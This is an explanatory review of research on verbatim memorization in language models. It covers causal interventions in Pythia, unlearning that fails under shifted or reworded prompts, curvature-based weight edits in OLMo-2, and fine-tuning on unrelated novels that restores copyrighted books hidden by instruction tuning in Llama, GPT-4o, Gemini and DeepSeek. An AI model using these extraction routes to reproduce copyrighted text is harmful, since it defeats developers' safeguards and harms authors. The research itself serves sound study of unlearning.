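Once the treatment model could recite the planted passages, Huang and colleagues studied what happens inside it during recall. They mainly used interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs a model on one text and replaces some of its activations with those from the same place in a run on another text. If the output changes, it depended on information in the replaced activations.

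The researchers gave the model a prompt that triggers a memorized passage, then replaced the vector of one prompt token in one layer with a vector from a random piece of the Pile. They repeated this for every prompt token and layer, and for each successive token of the recitation.

The first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel ends with "thank you very much", and most models with around 7 billion weights have memorized it. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* uses this sentence as an example. The word "thank" depends on the prompt, particularly on the vector for the name "Dursley" in a middle layer. "Much" depends only on the words "thank" and "very", which the model has just produced, and many people who have never read the book would finish the phrase the same way.

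The planted passages gave similar results. As a recitation went on, a smaller share of its tokens depended on the prompt. Many depended on nearby words in ways that resemble grammar, as a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one. When a passage had little structure, its tokens depended more on the rarer tokens in the prompt, much as Stoehr and colleagues had found. Most of the dependence on the prompt involved vectors from the middle layers, which encode something closer to meaning than to exact wording. This would explain why a prompt that conveys similar content in different words can sometimes trigger the same passage. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single vector in the prompt carries the whole memorized sequence.

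That conclusion holds for single vectors, but the method can miss information that is present in two places, because replacing one copy leaves the other intact. A token can also require memory even if it doesn't depend on the original prompt. For example, a model halfway through a sonnet can produce the next line from the lines it has already recited, but only if it has learned the sonnet.

Huang and colleagues took about 2,000 recited tokens from 120 memorized sequences and had the control model, which had learned nothing about the passages, predict each one. It got about a quarter of them right. A model can produce those tokens from general knowledge of language, so erasing its memory of the passage wouldn't stop it from producing them. The other three quarters required something that only the treatment model had learned.

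### The reuse ratio

To find out which parts of the model had changed, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the treatment model into the control model. Activations from one model are normally of little use in another, but these two had the same starting point and almost the same training. When the researchers copied the last-layer activations, the control model produced the memorized next token 85% of the time. Copying from a single layer could make it produce the first one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four.

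They then measured how far each layer of the control model could do the work of the same layer in the treatment model. For an MLP, the reuse ratio is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

Each $p$ is the share of cases in which the control model produces the memorized next token after a particular transfer:

- For $p_{\text{none}}$, the researchers copy the vectors entering the layer and the output of its attention heads, but the MLP still works from the control model's own activations.
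- For $p_{\text{in}}$, they also give the MLP the treatment model's input. The MLP processes it with the control model's weights, which have never been trained on the passage.
- For $p_{\text{out}}$, they copy the output of the treatment model's MLP as well, so nothing in the layer's result comes from the control model.

The denominator is everything the treatment model's MLP contributes to the prediction. The numerator is the part of this contribution that the control model's MLP can reproduce when given the right input.

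Suppose the control model produces the memorized token in 20% of cases under the first transfer, 44% under the second and 60% under the third. The treatment model's MLP adds 40 percentage points, and the control model's MLP recovers 24 of them, so $R = 24/40 = 0.6$. If the second figure were 32%, $R$ would be $12/40 = 0.3$, and most of the contribution would depend on weights that changed when the model learned the passage. $R$ is meaningless if an MLP contributes almost nothing to the prediction, because the denominator is then close to zero.

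The same calculation works for attention. In the 160M model, most MLPs and attention layers had a ratio above 50%. The exceptions, at around 30%, were the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention heads in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these early layers probably store memorized information, which agrees with the gradients that Stoehr and colleagues measured. They add that even a ratio of 30% makes it hard to isolate the memory, since the control model can still do part of what these layers do.

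This is the most direct evidence for entanglement in the study, but it has two limitations. The two models share all their training up to the checkpoint, so most of their weights must be nearly the same, and we should expect a fairly high ratio. A high ratio also doesn't show where the input came from. If an early layer has already written the crucial information into the vectors, every later layer can process it in the usual way and have a high ratio. The low ratios are more informative because nothing in the experiment's design would produce them. Together, the results show that recitation makes heavy use of general language machinery, but it may still start from a fairly small set of changed weights.

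Another limitation is that the reuse ratios come only from the 160M model, which is tiny by current standards. Huang and colleagues repeated the single-model interventions on 50 passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorized in its original training and got similar results, but they did not repeat the transfer between models at that size.

### Testing unlearned models with different prompts

If similar prompts can lead a model to the same passage, an unlearning method that blocks one prompt may not block the others. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M with 90 passages the model had memorized. They used three methods from the localization studies by Stoehr's and Chang's groups: gradient ascent; sparse fine-tuning, which updates only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients; and neuron pruning, which switches off neurons chosen by Hard Concrete. They applied each method to try to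 stop the model from continuing a passage after one particular 50-token prompt.

The researchers then tried that prompt and two kinds of variation on it. Shifted prompts covered a different span of the same passage, and reworded prompts replaced some of the words with similar ones. The table gives the average number of tokens in a 50-token continuation that matched the original passage. For the variations, the average uses the best result for each passage.

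| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, the model still recited 22% of the passages in full when given the original prompt, and 56% when given the prompt variations. Neuron pruning prevented recitation more reliably, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text. For example, when given the original prompt for Shakespeare's first sonnet, it repeated a saying about books and travel. When given a shifted prompt, it produced the sonnet again.

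The comparison is somewhat unequal because each passage was tested once with the original prompt and around a thousand times with variations. Some shifted prompts also included more of the passage, and longer prompts elicit more memorized text even from unedited models. The averages therefore exaggerate how much the prompt's wording matters. But a model that had lost a passage would not reproduce 50 tokens of it under any number of prompts, unless the text was predictable anyway, so for many passages these methods at best suppressed recall without removing the memorized text.

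The three methods are also old. *Hubble* tests newer ones on a larger model, including the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. Wei and colleagues took passages and biographies that they had planted 256 times in their 8-billion-weight model, and tried to make it forget half of them while keeping the rest. They had also trained a model without any planted text, so they knew exactly what an ideal result would look like. None of the three newer methods they tried achieved it. All of them weakened the model's memory of the material it was supposed to keep, as well as its performance on other text. Wei and colleagues measured loss and accuracy but did not vary the prompts, so their result supports the claim that unlearning is imprecise but does not show whether the forgotten passages were still recoverable.

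### What later work on Pythia has changed

Huang and colleagues compared models with and without a passage. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, instead followed passages that Pythia had memorized in its original training, and estimated how different parts of the training data helped or harmed each memory. They express the effect of one piece of training data on a passage's loss as

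$$\text{change in loss}=-\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here $u$ is the step in the weights that the piece of data causes, and $\|u\|$ is its size. $\Phi$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, so $\|\Phi\|$ measures how sensitive the passage is to changes in the weights. The cosine, or alignment, runs from −1 to 1. The step makes the passage more probable when the cosine is positive and pushes the model towards forgetting it when negative.

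They compared three groups of passages: 32 memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, 32 memorized passages that occurred five times or fewer, and 64 passages that the model could not recite. In Pythia 1B, training on a frequent memorized passage aligned strongly with that passage, at 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorized. Training on other text had a negative alignment with the frequent passages, so the model kept losing them and needed the repetitions to restore them. This offers an explanation for why Huang and colleagues found repetition necessary. Consistent with the earlier results, the losses were concentrated in the lowest layers, which were also the most sensitive to change, and the MLPs contributed most to the learning.

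The rare passages, by contrast, had almost no alignment with other training text, so the model memorized them without much repetition. Eichin and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of memorization, which would make repetition less essential than Huang and colleagues suggest. Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and text with obvious repeats, but they counted only exact copies of a continuation and did not test a model that had never seen it. When Huang and colleagues examined by hand passages that the model had apparently seen only once, most were templates or variants, and many of those could pass these filters.

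By step 10,000, Pythia 1B already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages correctly, around when its grasp of basic grammar levelled off. Huang and colleagues planted the passages they used to calculate reuse ratios after step 80,000, when the model had a full set of language features to build on. Passages a model memorizes while it is still learning the language may be stored differently, and nobody has calculated a reuse ratio for those.

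Deletion experiments pose the biggest challenge to the original study. Huang and colleagues argued that memorized text would be very difficult to isolate and suppress without making the model worse. Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights of Pythia 1B by how much they had contributed to learning the 64 memorized passages, excluded those that represent input tokens, and set the top-ranked weights to zero. Removing as few as two in every 100,000 weights stopped the model from reciting any of the 64 passages. The smaller deletions raised the loss on the comparison passages by less than 0.1, an increase in perplexity of about 10% at most. When they instead switched off a single attention head in the first layer, the same model could recite only six of the passages, but its performance on other text suffered more. They found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

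Changing very few weights can stop recitation, with modest damage on the text that Eichin and colleagues tested. But those weights, like the attention head that Stoehr and colleagues found, may be necessary for recall without storing the passages. Eichin and colleagues used one set of weights for all 64 passages, and most of those weights were in attention layers, even though most of the learning had happened in the MLPs. They say that the effects on robustness are unclear, and they measured recitation only with the standard 32-token prompts. An obvious next test would use shifted and reworded prompts, since neuron pruning also looked successful until Huang and colleagues tried those.

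## The OLMo experiment: reducing recitation by editing weights

Eichin and colleagues began with particular memorized passages and searched for the weights behind them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, looked for something that memorized text has in common, so that they could reduce recitation without a list of passages to delete. They mainly studied OLMo-2 7B, a model with seven billion weights and public training data. After their edit, the model recited very little of the memorized text they tested and still did well on logical reasoning, but it got worse at arithmetic and lost some factual knowledge.

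### Curvature for one passage and for many

Suppose someone changes a trained model's weights by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in a direction $d$. A direction is a fixed recipe for changing many weights together, such as raising one by 2 for every 1 that another falls. The loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\, \nabla L\cdot d+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, d^\top H d$$

The first term depends on the slope of the loss, which is close to zero after training because the weights have already moved in the directions that lower the loss. The second term depends on the Hessian $H$, a table of the loss's second derivatives, and $d^\top H d$ is the curvature of the loss along $d$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a curvature of 1 raises the loss by 0.005, which hardly matters, while a curvature of 100 raises it by 0.5.

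High curvature means the model's performance is brittle, which earlier research had linked to memorization. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed using the curvature around a single training image to measure how far a network had memorized it. They varied the image instead of the weights, but the idea is similar. A model that has learned a general rule can usually tolerate a small disturbance, while one that has memorized an exact answer may lose it.

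Merullo and colleagues deleted the flattest directions, although one might expect to find memorized text in the most sharply curved ones. They averaged the curvature over a large sample of text, which reverses the order, so the directions tied to memorized text end up among the flattest.

In a simple example, a model has memorized 1,000 passages, each with a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along the other passages' directions. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature along any one of these directions is $100/1{,}000 = 0.1$. Every passage also makes a little use of a shared direction, perhaps one that helps with grammar, and has a curvature of 1 along it. The average curvature along the shared direction is therefore 1, ten times the average along any single passage's direction, even though each passage's curvature is a hundred times higher along its own direction than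 along the shared one.

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) gives the same argument in general form. Averaging over a dataset $D$ shrinks a direction that matters to only one example by a factor of about $1/|D|$, while directions that many examples share add up.

The approach could fail on very common text, which can look like a general ability. In the toy calculation, if 20 of the 1,000 passages were copies of one text, the average curvature along that text's direction would be 2, and it would rank above the grammar direction. This may be why the edited OLMo model could still continue the opening of the United States Constitution, though the other methods that Merullo and colleagues tried left that passage intact too.

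### Splitting a weight matrix into directions

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, so its Hessian would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues approximated it with K-FAC instead of computing it. Martens and Grosse invented K-FAC to make training faster and described it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015).

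K-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix, $F$, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in its weights and can stand in for the Hessian here. Let $a$ be the vector of activations entering a weight matrix $W$, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Changing $W$ in the direction $uv^\top$ makes it add a little more of $u$ to its output whenever the input points along $v$. The curvature along this direction is the average of $(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2$ over many tokens. It is high if inputs often point along $v$ and the loss is sensitive to outputs along $u$.

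K-FAC replaces the average of this product with the product of two averages:

$$E[(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2]\approx E[(u\cdot g)^2]\;E[(v\cdot a)^2]$$

One factor now involves only gradients and the other only activations, so two much smaller tables are enough. They are $G=E[gg^\top]$ and $A=E[aa^\top]$, the covariances of the gradients and of the activations (without subtracting the means). The approximation for the whole matrix is

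$$F\approx G\otimes A$$

where $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the other. In the example above, $G$ and $A$ together have 116 million entries. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" that is unlikely ever to be exact, but found it fairly accurate in practice.

Merullo and colleagues calculated $G$ and $A$ from about 20 million tokens of training text. Each table has a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. Those of $G$ are $u_i$, with sizes $\lambda_i$, and those of $A$ are $v_j$, with sizes $\mu_j$. Any weight matrix is a sum of pieces built from these pairs:

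$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$$

Each piece takes the input's component along $v_j$ and produces output along $u_i$, and its curvature is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The researchers ranked the pieces by curvature, kept the highest until they accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. They did this to two of the three weight matrices in the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. They did not change the attention heads.

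Before editing any weights, they checked whether memorized text produces stronger activations along the flat directions than other text does. At the input to the layer-22 MLP, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23% stronger on memorized passages, while activations along the most curved tenth were 26% stronger on other text.

The method ranks the pieces without using information about which passages are memorized. To choose the layers, however, Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that worked best on known memorized passages. The fact that editing layers 23 to 25 worked therefore doesn't show that the text is stored there. Those layers may be where recitation is easiest to interrupt without much other damage.

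### How much recitation the edit stopped

The researchers collected 1,000 memorized passages from Dolma, a public dataset used to train OLMo. Given 64 tokens of a passage, the original model could produce the next 48. The researchers used half of the passages to tune the methods and the other half to test them. They also tested the methods on 512 historical quotations that were not used for tuning. For these, the model had to produce only the last eight tokens.

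They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to switch off to make memorized passages less likely, with a penalty for selecting weights that matter for other text. It needs examples of memorized text for training. In the original tests on Pythia 6.9B, it reduced the share of memorized passages the model recited from 89.3% to 6.5%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7.

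Another comparison method, truncated SVD (singular value decomposition), splits a weight matrix into pieces, ranks them by how much each contributes to the matrix, and deletes the smallest. The ranking requires no data.

| OLMo-2 7B | Dolma passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
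| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Truncated SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The methods differed most on the quotations. BalancedSubnet was trained on Dolma passages and worked well on other Dolma passages, but the model still recited most of the quotations. The curvature edit prevented it from reciting most of them, which suggests that the edit affects something memorized texts have in common.

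It is less certain that curvature is the best way to find that common feature. Truncated SVD, which ranks pieces without measuring curvature, did about as well on this model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may agree, because a trained matrix may respond most strongly to the most common kinds of input. But in the one-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, the curvature edit did better, leaving 27.7% of the quotations recitable, against 39.6% for SVD and 57.0% for BalancedSubnet. SVD also occasionally produced odd or incoherent text.

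Exact-match scores may make all three methods look more thorough than they are. A model that got each token right 93% of the time, independently, would complete a 48-token passage only about 3% of the time. Some of the outputs the researchers print show that a small error is enough to fail. Given the start of the first Harry Potter novel, the edited model continued "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they". This would count as a failed recitation because "London" is not in the novel's opening sentence, but the model plainly still has much of the sentence.

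In other cases, the model seems to have lost the wording but kept the style. The original model continued Emily Dickinson's "Heaven is what I cannot" with "reach!" and the apple on the tree, as in the poem. The edited model wrote "go! The Earth—is what I know!" The model edited with BalancedSubnet often responded to memorized prompts by repeating the word "measure", so a user could tell that something had interfered with the answer.

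Merullo and colleagues also used a looser test, which counts a continuation as recited if it differs from the original by no more than a quarter of its length. On this test, the edited model still recited 8.8% of the Dolma passages and 23.8% of the quotations, compared with 11.0% and 79.0% for BalancedSubnet. Near-misses like the Dursley sentence are therefore not the main reason for the low scores. But even this test can underestimate how much a model has memorized, since one wrong token early on can make the rest of the continuation diverge from the original.

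### From recitation to reasoning

Merullo and colleagues ran the edited model on a range of standard tests. They found that its abilities declined by very different amounts:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
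| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The researchers tested the model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, both with and without the relevant Wikipedia article. After the edit, its score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it had the article. The edited model can still find answers in an article, so much of the damage must be to the facts it had stored.

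The losses in mathematics came largely from calculation errors. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly got 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. It then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On GSM8K, a set of such word problems, editing lowered the model's score from 67.5% to 44.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, but its computer science score hardly changed.

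The model may have memorized many sums as facts, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for few other texts. Both explanations predict low average curvature, and Merullo and colleagues cannot tell which is right. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the research, compares the effect to people's reliance on multiplication tables for mental arithmetic. But part of the weights can be rarely used without being a memory, so a flat direction does not necessarily hold memorized material.

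The evidence that editing improved reasoning is weaker than the evidence that reasoning survived it. The largest gain was on evaluating Boolean expressions, where the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Merullo and colleagues give "False or not (True) and False" as an example of better reasoning, because the original model answered "True" and the edited one correctly answered "False". But the edited model grouped the terms incorrectly and then evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, and the two mistakes happened to produce the right answer.

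The researchers could partly explain the pattern from the model's activations in the edited layers, which lay further along the flat directions on the tasks where its performance fell most. For example, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA, a set of science questions on which the model's score barely fell.

The edit impaired recall of rare facts the most. Merullo and colleagues compared 26 kinds of factual relation, ordered roughly from rare to common. The edited model's accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while its knowledge of countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed very little. The order is approximate because it is based on how regularly an earlier version of OLMo, trained on different data, represented each relation, which tends to correlate with how often the facts appear.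 The relations also differ in ways other than rarity. For example, companies change chief executives, so the training data may contain several answers. Still, the result is in the direction the toy calculation predicts, since a fact that few texts use contributes little to the average. Whether the edit would also impair hazardous knowledge depends partly on how rare that knowledge is.

Bernstein and colleagues derived a version of this problem exactly in a simple linear model. It learns from $n$ examples with $r$ useful features and $d$ features that are pure noise, each with a variance of 1. A useful feature becomes impossible to separate cleanly from the noise if its variance is below

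$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

If $n-r$ is 10,000 and $d$ is 2,500, the threshold is 1.5. A feature that varies less than this may be real and useful, but deleting the flat directions will delete some of it along with the noise. More data lowers the threshold towards 1 but doesn't remove it. A language model is far more complicated, so this calculation can't predict which facts an edit will damage. But it does show that a procedure of this kind can lose weak, useful information even when it works as intended.

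BalancedSubnet did much less damage to facts and arithmetic than the curvature edit, scoring 76.6% on TriviaQA from memory and 61.0% on GSM8K. It did more harm on some other tasks, including sorting words and judging whether sentences about sports are plausible. Because BalancedSubnet preserved more knowledge but also left more of the quotations intact, part of the curvature edit's success against unfamiliar quotations may come from deleting rarely used information of every kind.

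### What the result says about entanglement

The edit stopped nearly all of OLMo's recitation without ruining its reasoning. Huang and colleagues concluded from the Pythia experiment that recitation is "intertwined with the LM's general capabilities". The OLMo result is good evidence against the strongest form of the entanglement hypothesis, in which recitation and reasoning depend on the same weight directions to the same degree.

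The results fit a weaker form of the entanglement claim well. The edit raised perplexity by a fifth, and no choice of threshold has yet separated recitation from factual recall and arithmetic. Memorized text seems to share more weights with these abilities than with logical reasoning, so the degree of entanglement depends on the ability.

The Pythia results also conflict less with this edit than they first appear to. The high reuse ratios there showed that most layers of a model that had never seen a passage could still process information about it when given that information. Recitation could therefore rely largely on general mechanisms but still depend on narrow parts of the weights for the specific content. Deleting those parts would stop the recitation and leave the general mechanisms in place.

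Similar evidence comes from image models, where researchers can be surer what a model has memorized. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image classifier built much like a language model, on photographs of which 10% had random wrong labels. The model gave 81.6% of these mislabelled photographs the wrong label it had learned before the edit, and 3.5% afterwards. The share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The model had evidently learned to recognize many of the mislabelled objects, but the memorized labels had been hiding this. Random labels are an easier case than language, however, because they are unrelated to the general rules the model learns, whereas a memorized sentence also follows the rules of grammar.

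Bernstein and colleagues repeated the approach with the exact Fisher matrix, which they could compute because their models were small. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to an image classifier's training data. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, the classifier was nearly as accurate as before on real photographs but recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, they could not separate accuracy on photographs from memorization of the noise images.

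The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, editing all the layers together worked when the researchers measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, but largely failed when they included mislabelled ones. Language model developers have no equally clean sample, since they don't know everything their models have memorized.

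None of these experiments deletes chosen information. The curvature edit separates material by how widely the model uses it, so it does not distinguish a news article from a proverb, or a dangerous fact from an obscure harmless one. Bernstein and colleagues say that such edits are not unlearning for this reason. They tried to make the method more precise by deleting only the directions that mattered most to a single training image. With ordinary photographs, this had little effect on other images. But deleting nine such directions for one noise image reduced the classifier's accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, so even arbitrary memorized items overlapped with one another.

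In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) targeted individual passages memorized by the first OLMo-7B. They changed the vectors that a few neurons add to the model's running sum, rather than switching the neurons off, to make selected words of a passage less likely. They made at most five such changes for each of 634 passages, restoring the original model each time. After each edit, they generated 21 continuations of the passage's original prompt in various ways. For 24% of the passages, at least one continuation came close to the memorized text. They aimed only to suppress a known continuation of a known prompt, and do not claim to have removed the information.

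Merullo and colleagues tested their edit with the shifted prompts from the Pythia study. On average, the edited model matched 6.6 tokens of a passage with the original prompt and 13.3 with shifted ones. For BalancedSubnet, the figures were 4.6 and 9.8. Merullo and colleagues point out that gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning did much worse in the earlier study. They leave out neuron pruning, which did about as well as their method, though it was tested on a smaller model and different passages.

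Some of the 13.3 tokens may be ordinary predictable text, and we can't tell how many without a version of OLMo that never saw the passages. But the prompts alone doubled the match length, so at least some of the memorized text was probably still in the weights. This is unsurprising because the edit left 29 of the 32 layers untouched. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and expect that memorized text would tend to resurface if someone trained the edited model further.

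Goodfire describes the method as "not yet mature" and suggests that developers might apply it and then retrain the useful abilities it damages, such as arithmetic. That extra training could also restore some of the recitation. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same flat directions to add information, because changes there do little harm to a model's general abilities. By the same reasoning, further training could restore a deleted passage through changes in those directions without disturbing much else.

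## Books that return after safety training: Llama 3.1 and commercial models

Merullo and colleagues expected memorized text to resurface if someone trained their edited model further. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) saw further training bring back memorized text in much larger models. The developers of these models had made the text hard to extract but had not tried to delete it.

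The developers had used instruction tuning, fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They train the model on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers until it follows most requests and declines others, including requests for long stretches of copyrighted books. Instruction tuning is not an unlearning method, so its failures don't show that deliberately unlearned facts or passages would come back as easily, though some do. But it changes the weights and stops most recitation, so, as with unlearning, it is unclear whether the text is gone or only suppressed.

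### One model, measured three times

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in two versions, a base model that had only been pretrained and a model that had also been instruction-tuned. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the same copyrighted books each version could reproduce. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on novels by Haruki Murakami and measured it again. They measured coverage, the percentage of a book's words that the model reproduces in matches of at least five words.

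| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage of the tested books |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5–24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami's novels | 49.7–80.3% |

The drop after instruction tuning is consistent with either removal or suppression. The later rise points to suppression because the tested books were not in the fine-tuning data. A model can't learn the wording of one author's novel from another author's, so the wording that came back must have stayed in the weights while the model was failing to produce it.

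The argument can be put in terms of Deeb and Roger's definition, under which removal leaves weights that share no information with the removed text. Write $Y$ for the wording of a tested book, $\theta_2$ for the weights after instruction tuning and $\theta_3$ for the weights after the fine-tuning on Murakami. If Murakami's novels contain no information about $Y$, then

$$I(\theta_3;Y)\le I(\theta_2;Y)$$

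Fine-tuning on unrelated text can make information about a book easier to extract from a model's weights, but it can't add any. If the fine-tuned model can recite the book, the weights contained at least as much information about it before fine-tuning.

The model could also have got some wording from the prompts, which described parts of the tested books, so Liu and colleagues excluded matches that repeated a prompt's phrases. For the commercial models, they also checked whether descriptions that shared more with the original passage led to longer recitations. They found almost no relationship, with every correlation within 0.09 of zero.

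Llama's restored scores are lower than the base model's best. Some of the text may have been lost, or the fine-tuning may have brought back only part of what was still there. Coverage can't distinguish between these possibilities, for the same reason that the low scores after instruction tuning couldn't show that the text had been removed.

Anyone who tested only the instruction-tuned model would have found those low scores reassuring. To see how much coverage arises by chance, Liu and colleagues compared what fine-tuned models wrote about one book with the text of an unrelated book, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. They measured this on models other than Llama, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that for at least one book, the instruction-tuned Llama scored about as low as a model with no memory of the book would.

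Two French novels followed the same pattern. The fine-tuning text was entirely in English, so the model can't have picked up the novels' phrases from the Murakami translations.

### Which fine-tuning text brings the books back

Liu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on three models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.1. They tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and it never matched more than 26 words in a row. It answered the requests by describing the right events in its own words, so instruction tuning had done more than teach it to refuse.

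After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on 51 books by 32 other authors. The comparison with the models before fine-tuning is less complete for Gemini and DeepSeek, because the cost led the researchers to rely on preliminary tests for those two. These tests gave results similar to GPT-4o's.

How much of a book the model reproduced depended on the book, not on whose novels the model had been fine-tuned on. When the researchers paired five other training authors with test authors at random, coverage of each book differed by an average of only 3% from the result after fine-tuning on Murakami.

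Two further controls used fine-tuning text with no copyright problem. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had about the same effect as Murakami's. Machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long recitations. Liu and colleagues note that earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. If weaker safety training were enough to bring the books back, the machine-written stories would probably have done so too.

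Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, since Woolf's novels are almost certainly in the models' pretraining data and the machine-written stories are not. They think fine-tuning on familiar books restores a model's access to text it already stores. This is plausible, but Woolf's prose also differs from the stories in style and vocabulary, and either difference could matter. The researchers also tried these two controls on only one book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. It is safer to conclude that fine-tuning on literary text restored recall, and that the text did not have to be related to the books the models recalled.

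### How much of the coverage is recitation

Coverage combines matches from many outputs, and a match needs only five words. The first two lines of Shakespeare's first sonnet show what this can do:

> From fairest creatures we desire increase,
> That thereby beauty's rose might never die

Suppose one output contains "fairest creatures we desire increase" and another contains "beauty's rose might never die". Together they cover 10 of the passage's 13 words, or 77%, although neither output reproduced more than five words in a row. Adding outputs can raise the score but never lower it, whether the matches come from memory or luck.

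Most coverage in the experiments came from short matches. Liu and colleagues assigned each covered word to the longest match that included it. When the models were fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, 76.6% of covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of fifty or more. Since average coverage was 48.5%, matches of fifty or more words made up roughly 2.7% of an average book.

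The chance level of 11.1% can't be used to tell how many of the short matches came from memory, because it was measured on pairs of unrelated books. A model writing about the right scene will use some of the same names, objects and stock phrases as the author, even if it has never seen the book. The untuned GPT-4o wrote about the right scenes and still scored only 7.4%, but its prose was ornate and unlike that of most of the novels. A model that has learned to write like a novelist should match more five-word phrases for that reason alone.

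The results for individual books show how little coverage can tell us. These are for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami:

| Book | Coverage | Longest match in one output (words) | Separate matches of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.9% | 394 | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 79.2% | 467 | 485 |
| *The Client* | 47.2% | 20 | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 25.4% | 15 | 0 |
| *Midnight's Children* | 22.6% | 103 | 36 |

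GPT-4o's coverage of John Grisham's thriller *The Client* is 47%, twice its coverage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*. Yet the model reproduced dozens of long passages from Rushdie's novel and none from Grisham's. The 47% coverage is therefore weak evidence that the model stored *The Client* at all.

The long matches are much harder to attribute to chance. Fifty words is well above the fifty-token threshold that Carlini and Lee's group used, and a match of 467 consecutive words from *The Hunger Games* cannot be an accident. Matches of at least fifty words cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. Clearly, GPT-4o stored large parts of these books and instruction tuning did not remove them.

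The same reasoning applies to Llama's three-stage result, which also depends on coverage. *The Client* shows that a book can score near the bottom of the restored range, 49.7%, with few or no long recitations. This is less likely for a score near the top, 80.3%, because in the three other models every book with coverage above 65% had at least one unbroken match of more than 75 words. The base Llama model also had matched stretches of up to 2,680 words. The evidence for suppression is therefore strong for the books with the highest restored coverage and weaker for the rest.

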